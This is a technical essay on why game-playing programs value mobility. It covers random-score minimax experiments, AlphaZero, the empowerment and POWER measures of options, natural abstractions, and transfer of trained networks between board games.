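Extra moves also help a player who judges them badly. Suppose the true values of moves are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the player's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. Choosing the best-looking of two moves then gains 0.40 on average over a random move, and choosing the best-looking of 20 gains 1.32. With perfect judgement, the gains would be 0.56 and 1.87.

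The calculation assumes that the extra moves are as good on average as the others. If they are all blunders, they cannot help a perfect player, and they give an imperfect one more chances to make a mistake. This is why Sämisch's twenty-odd legal moves against Nimzowitsch helped him so little.

It also assumes that the moves' values are independent. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, argues that positions reached from the same parent tend to have similar values. Early mathematical models ignored this clustering and wrongly predicted that deeper search would make a program's judgement worse. Clustering also reduces the benefit of extra moves. If the values of a position's moves had a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the gain from choosing the best of 20 would halve, from 1.87 to 0.93.

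### Searching with random scores

A minimax search, the traditional method in chess programs, assumes that each player chooses the best move available. In 1994, Don Beal and Martin Smith tested minimax search with an evaluation function that returns random numbers. Smith's *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (2000) reprints their paper.

Two chess programs played each other. Both searched to the same depth and recognised checkmate and stalemate, but neither had any knowledge of chess beyond the rules. The first gave a random score to each position at the end of its search that was not checkmate or stalemate. The second scored all such positions 0 and chose at random between moves with equal scores.

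Beal and Smith repeated the experiment with programs that counted material and used random numbers only to break ties in material. In another version, the programs played out any captures before counting material. The table shows the score of the program with random numbers against its opponent, with each figure based on 200 to 1,000 games.

| Search depth (half-moves) | Random numbers only | Material, then random | Material after captures, then random |
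|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| 2 | 55.1% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 55.7% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 63.7% | 97.0% |

At a depth of one half-move, both programs choose moves at random. With deeper search, the program using random scores wins easily, although the results differ between odd and even depths. Beal and Smith stopped games after 200 moves and awarded them to the side with more material, but this rule affected fewer than 5% of the games at depths of two or more.

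Their explanation is mobility. The more moves a player has, the higher the best random score among those moves is likely to be, so the search favours positions where its own side has many moves and the opponent has few. The search wins because such positions also tend to contain more winning moves.

Suppose a search looks two half-moves ahead, and one of White's moves leaves Black with one reply while another leaves Black with three. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so White should avoid the move that leads to the lowest of the four scores. Each reply is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the search picks the more restrictive move with probability 3/4. In general, if two moves leave *a* and *b* replies, the search picks the first with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*).

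Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, prove a similar result for any search depth. One white move dominates another if, at every later level of the search, it gives Black no more choices and White no fewer. A search with random scores is at least as likely to pick the dominating move as the other. The proof assumes that all positions at the same level below a given move have the same number of moves. It also covers only pairs where one move dominates the other, and in real games often neither does.

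The theorem shows which moves the search prefers, but whether those moves are good depends on the game. Beal and Smith's results suggest that in chess they usually are, at least at a very low level of play. These results, like Stephenson and colleagues' tests, are a better answer to Turing's objection than Slater's statistics. But the experiment did not count the players' moves, and its programs play far worse than any program with a simple chess evaluation.

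A search with random scores also differs from one that counts moves at the end of each line, because it is affected by the choices available at every depth. In *An Answer*, a reply to a reader's question, Beal (1994) suggests that random scores might even do better than move counts in very deep searches.

The search has no reason to prefer one line of play over another when they all offer the same number of moves, as they do in Hex until the game ends. Beal expected little benefit in Go for the same reason, unless the program also counts captured stones, but had not tested this.

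### How much carries over to AlphaZero

AlphaZero's search averages evaluations instead of taking the maximum. According to Silver and colleagues, the network's errors then tend to cancel out, whereas a minimax search can carry its largest errors back to the first move.

A plain average of random scores is 0.5 however many moves there are, so equal attention to every move would remove the effect. But AlphaZero visits promising moves more often. Suppose it spends 60% of its visits on the move with the highest score and divides the rest equally among the others. The others average half the highest score, so the position is worth

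$$\left(0.6 + \frac{0.4}{2}\right)\frac{n}{n+1} = 0.8\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This is 0.53 with two moves and 0.76 with 20. Under these assumptions, 80% of the effect remains.

The effect is probably much smaller in practice. AlphaZero's network gives similar positions similar values, even when it is badly wrong about all of them, so its errors don't behave like independent random numbers. A search of 800 simulations also cannot examine every move at each level the way Beal and Smith's programs did.

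Even a small preference for mobility could affect learning. Beal pointed out in 1994 that a program could make progress in an unfamiliar game, even far from the end, by starting with random evaluations, learning to imitate the results of its own searches, and repeating the process. AlphaZero's policy head also learns to imitate its search. If the early searches favour mobility, the policy could learn this preference before the value head has learned much about who wins.

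The timing in chess gives little support to a large effect of this kind, because mobility had no reliable weight in the surrogate model until after 8,000 training steps. However, the surrogate approximated the value head, and a preference that entered through the policy might appear in the value head only later.

### Measuring options without a goal

The formula *n*/(*n* + 1) measures options only in a very simple model. Researchers outside game programming have proposed more general measures, two of which come close to the everyday idea of keeping options open.

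#### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, present empowerment as a general form of mobility and mention mobility's usefulness in Othello. Their examples come from ordinary life: money gives a person more options, and social status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates. They define empowerment as the greatest amount of information that an agent could send to its own future sensors through its actions. For *n* steps, it is

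$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_{t+n} \mid s)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about the actions from the later sensor state $S_{t+n}$. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random.

If each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, the information equals the uncertainty about the outcome, which is greatest when every reachable outcome is equally likely. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, gives this maximum as the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and distinguish. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) includes a recent version of the proof.

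White has 20 possible first moves in chess, each leading to a different position, so White's one-step empowerment is log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. Each doubling of the number of positions adds one bit. In the Danish Gambit position, White's 48 moves would give 5.58 bits and Black's 29 would give 4.86.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) says that empowerment in a deterministic world is basically a measure of mobility or reachability. Over more than one step, empowerment differs from a count of move sequences because it counts each reachable position only once. For example, if White could make two moves in a row, a3 then b3 would lead to the same position as b3 then a3.

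Chess is deterministic, but a player's own moves do not determine the position after the opponent's reply. Most work on empowerment also assumes that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance, without reacting to what happens. A measure based on this assumption would not capture the value of a bridge in Hex, which is safe because White can wait to see which of the two cells Black takes. *Empowerment* describes a version that allows such reactions, but it is harder to calculate.

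#### POWER

Alexander Turner and colleagues define a different measure, called POWER, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). It is the value that an agent could obtain from a state with the best possible behaviour, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

*R* is a reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward available under *R*, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The formula subtracts the reward of the current state, because the agent is already there, and the fraction at the front rescales the result.

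Suppose an agent can move to any of *n* states and must then stay there forever. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1). The earlier model of uncertain moves gave the same formula, but there the goal was fixed and the player did not know which move served it best. In this model, the agent knows what each choice leads to, and the average is over the goals it might have.

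Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options, in a precise sense, have more POWER, and that under certain conditions keeping options open is optimal for most goals. They also prove that POWER changes little between states when the agent can easily go back. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), bounds the difference in average optimal value between states one step apart. In chess, these results suggest paying most attention to captures and pawn moves, which a player can never undo.

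#### Why self-play does not train for either measure

AlphaZero's training rewards only the result of the game, not the number of positions it can reach or its success at other goals.

Checkmate shows the difference most clearly. It ends the game, so the position can no longer change and the winner's empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. A program that maximised empowerment would therefore avoid giving checkmate, while AlphaZero's training rewards it.

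POWER can also rank positions in the wrong order. Suppose player A has one legal move, which wins, and player B has ten moves that lose in ten different ways. If we gave each final position a random reward between 0 and 1, the best reward available would average 1/2 for A and 10/11 for B. POWER would therefore rank B's position higher, even though A wins the game and B loses. We can't tell from a theorem about most goals whether it applies to the goal of winning at chess.

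Both measures also usually treat the agent's surroundings as fixed, but in self-play the opponent learns too and tries to take away the options that matter most.

A network might still develop something like POWER for goals within the game. Early in a chess game, a player cannot know whether winning will require attacking the king, promoting a pawn or capturing a weak pawn. A position that serves many of these aims may be more likely to lead to a win than one that serves a single aim. Averaging over these aims could therefore help the network predict the result, although no training signal directly rewards the averaging.

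### Three explanations for mobility in a trained network

A trained network could contain a measure of mobility for at least three reasons:

- **A predictor for one game:** mobility helps forecast the result of chess or Othello, as doubled pawns do in chess, and the network has learned how much it counts in that game.
- **A trace of short look-ahead:** the number of moves is a cheap substitute for examining them, or the network has copied a search that favours positions with many moves.
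- **A general notion:** the network has a concept of options that applies to many games, and different learners converge on it.

These explanations can overlap. For example, a network might first pick up mobility from its search and keep it because mobility predicts results. But their predictions partly differ, as the table shows.

| Explanation | Clearly won positions | A new game | Learners of other designs |
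|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor for one game | Extra moves hardly affect the forecast | Little or no head start, unless moves matter in the same way | Agree about the same game |
| Trace of short look-ahead | Extra moves stop mattering once the look-ahead reaches the win | The search recreates the preference, whatever the network has learned | Depend less on mobility if they look further ahead |
| General notion | The network still tracks options, even if its forecast ignores them | A head start wherever options are valuable | Develop similar measures in different games |

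A forecast that is already close to certain has little room to rise, so low sensitivity to mobility in won positions fits all three explanations. Researchers would also have to look at the activations. If a probe fitted to undecided positions still measured options accurately in won ones, the concept would at least not depend on whether it helped the forecast. The published surrogate model for AlphaZero did not separate won positions from others.

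The available evidence suggests that agents in won positions are indifferent to how they win. Lovering and colleagues' Hex agent often took longer than necessary to complete a certain win, and AlphaZero often stalemated its opponent instead of giving checkmate when both counted as wins. A reward based only on the result doesn't favor one certain win over another, whether or not the learner has a notion of options.

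Researchers could test the second explanation by fitting the surrogate model twice, once to the value head's forecast and once to the value after a deep search of the same position. If mobility is mainly a substitute for looking ahead, its weight should be clearly smaller in the second fit. King's recollection that a mobility term equals about one half-move of search fits this explanation, and Leela's network does represent some future moves. But Moriarty and Miikkulainen's Othello networks developed a mobility strategy without any search, so copying their own search cannot be how all networks learn to value mobility.

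### The argument from natural abstractions

If natural abstractions exist, the human concepts in AlphaZero's network may come from chess itself rather than from human habits. Other learners should then find these concepts too, and the same may be true of concepts in other fields. *ASoT Natural abstractions and AlphaZero* draws roughly this conclusion from the experiments by McGrath and colleagues.

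The post also mentions the positions where a queen is about to be captured, in which even the network's disagreements with Stockfish made sense to people. McGrath and colleagues write that this example was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried, so they did not choose it for its clarity.

One reply, from a footnote in the post, is that the result isn't that surprising because chess is something of a toy example. The rules define pieces, squares and captures precisely, and AlphaZero's input has a separate grid for each type of piece. Two learners therefore have much less room to form different concepts than they would with photographs or speech.

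A second reply is that McGrath and colleagues mostly looked for concepts that people had already defined. Finding many of them shows that the network's knowledge overlaps with human knowledge, but not how much of its knowledge lies outside human knowledge. Go programs' failure to defend rings of stones also shows that a learned concept can match the human one in ordinary positions but differ in unusual ones.

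The repeated AlphaZero runs agree well on mobility, but they share one design. Smith's thesis lets us compare piece values across more varied designs. Smith used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each forecast towards later ones, to train a program with five weights, one for each piece type other than the king. The program played against itself using minimax search and no neural network. The table compares the values it learned at two search depths with those that Tomašev and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero's games.

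| Learner | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's program, depth 5 | 1 | 2.14 | 2.49 | 4.06 | 8.11 |
| Smith's program, depth 6 | 1 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 5.08 | 10.68 |
| AlphaZero | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |

The last two rows agree well for such different learners, and Smith's five runs at each depth gave similar values. But the values also depended on search depth, with a knight worth 2.7 to 2.9 pawns at even depths and only 1.7 to 2.1 at odd ones. What a program learns is evidently adjusted to its search, so two learners that search differently could also develop different measures of mobility.

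Smith's program had no mobility term, but another version learned a separate bonus for each piece on each square. These bonuses reflect where pieces do well, and the number of moves is only one of the reasons. Mobility seems to explain the white knight's bonus, which was 1.45 on d5 or e5, where it has up to eight moves, and 0.64 on a1, where it has at most two. But a white rook's bonus was 1.11 on a7 and 0.09 on a1, although a rook has 14 moves from either square on an empty board. Mobility may explain part of this difference too, because rooks are often blocked in on the first rank, but rooks on the seventh rank also attack pawns.

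The natural-abstraction argument could be right about chess without supporting a general notion of options. If every strong chess learner came to value mobility, that would show that mobility is a natural concept for chess, but not that the same concept also serves in Othello or Hex. Transfer between games is a more direct test of a general concept.

### Moving a trained network to another game

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so AlphaZero's success in three games shows that the training method is general, but not that anything learned in one game helped in another. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also distinguishes reusing an algorithm from transferring a trained policy.

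#### AlphaZero-type networks

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) moved trained networks directly between games and between variants of the same game. They trained AlphaZero-type programs on many games in the Ludii system, for 20 hours each. The networks work on boards of any size because every layer applies the same small filters across the whole board.

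Games also differ in their pieces and types of move. The team matched each input grid in the new game to the grid with the closest meaning in the old one, such as the positions of a player's stones, and copied the corresponding weights. But when a network is transferred from a game like chess to one like Go, it loses almost everything its policy head learned about moving pieces, because Go stones stay where they are placed.

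The team then played the transferred network, without further training, against one trained on the new game. Between different games, it usually won close to 0% of the time. The exceptions were between close relatives:

- from Minishogi, a small form of shogi, to full shogi: 97%
- from three kinds of shogi to Hasami Shogi: 20–50%
- from several games about making lines to Connect 6: more than 30%

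Networks also often did well when moved to a larger board with no other change, sometimes winning every game. This is partly because games on small boards are quicker, so networks trained on them got more training in the same number of hours. But networks rarely won many games when transferred between variants with different winning conditions, including Hex and a version where completing a chain loses.

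In a second test, the transferred networks trained for another 20 hours on the new game before playing. Transfer then helped in many cases, especially between line-making games. But networks that had first learned Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, often had win rates far below 50% in ordinary Hex, so training them from scratch would have worked better.

Both games reward having two ways to complete a connection, so one might expect it to help if the networks had learned that idea in a general form. However, the patterns that connect stones differ between the games, and a network might have learned the idea but fail to recognise where it applies. Soemers and colleagues suggest another cause. Some versions of Diagonal Hex often end in ties, which are impossible in Hex, so the value head may have learned forecasts that do not fit Hex.

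On the whole, the results fit game-specific knowledge best, but they are weak evidence against a general notion of options, because a single badly matched layer can ruin a network's play even if its other layers contain something useful. Successful transfer is ambiguous too, because a network transferred from Minishogi to shogi keeps much knowledge besides any measure of mobility, including how the shared pieces move. The team did not probe for mobility. Probing for it before and after transfer, and removing that information from some networks before the extra training, would show whether it contributed.

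*General Board Game Concepts* (2021) says that transfer between games can fail or do harm because their goals and strategies differ. It proposes describing games by their concepts to predict what will transfer, since a policy might transfer when a value function does not.

#### Patterns in the game tree

An earlier study, *General Game Learning using Knowledge Transfer* (Banerjee and Stone, 2007), avoided the problem of matching boards by describing positions only by what could happen in the next two half-moves. Its program marked each outcome as a win, a loss, a draw or still open, and then merged identical branches. In tic-tac-toe it found 12 patterns, including forks, where the player can win next turn whatever the opponent does.

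The program learned a value for each pattern in tic-tac-toe and used it as a starting estimate in small versions of Othello, Connect-4 and Go. It learned faster in all three than a program without this knowledge. The program transferred knowledge of threats between quite different games, but not knowledge of mobility, because it deliberately discards the number of moves by merging identical branches. It therefore treats a fork with two winning continuations the same as a fork with five.

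Ordinary look-ahead did even better against an opponent that took wins and avoided losses when it could see them. The transferred values were more useful in Othello against opponents that played randomly or badly, because the values reflected how such opponents behave. One pattern was worth 40 points out of 100 against the careful opponent and 58 against the bad one. Under perfect play, a pattern's value cannot depend on the opponent, so this is another case where an option's value comes partly from the players' mistakes.

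#### Language models that learn from games

More recent work trains language models through self-play and tests them on games they weren't trained on. *Stratagem* (2026) reports higher scores than an earlier method on three such games, by 0.20 on both Snake and Pig Dice and by 0.08 on Truth and Deception. It attributes the gains to reasoning patterns rather than tricks for particular games.

These models are better subjects than AlphaZero in one respect, because a single set of weights handles several games. But before playing, they were trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included advice to keep one's options open. If researchers found a general notion of options in such a model, they would still have to work out how much of it came from play and how much from text.
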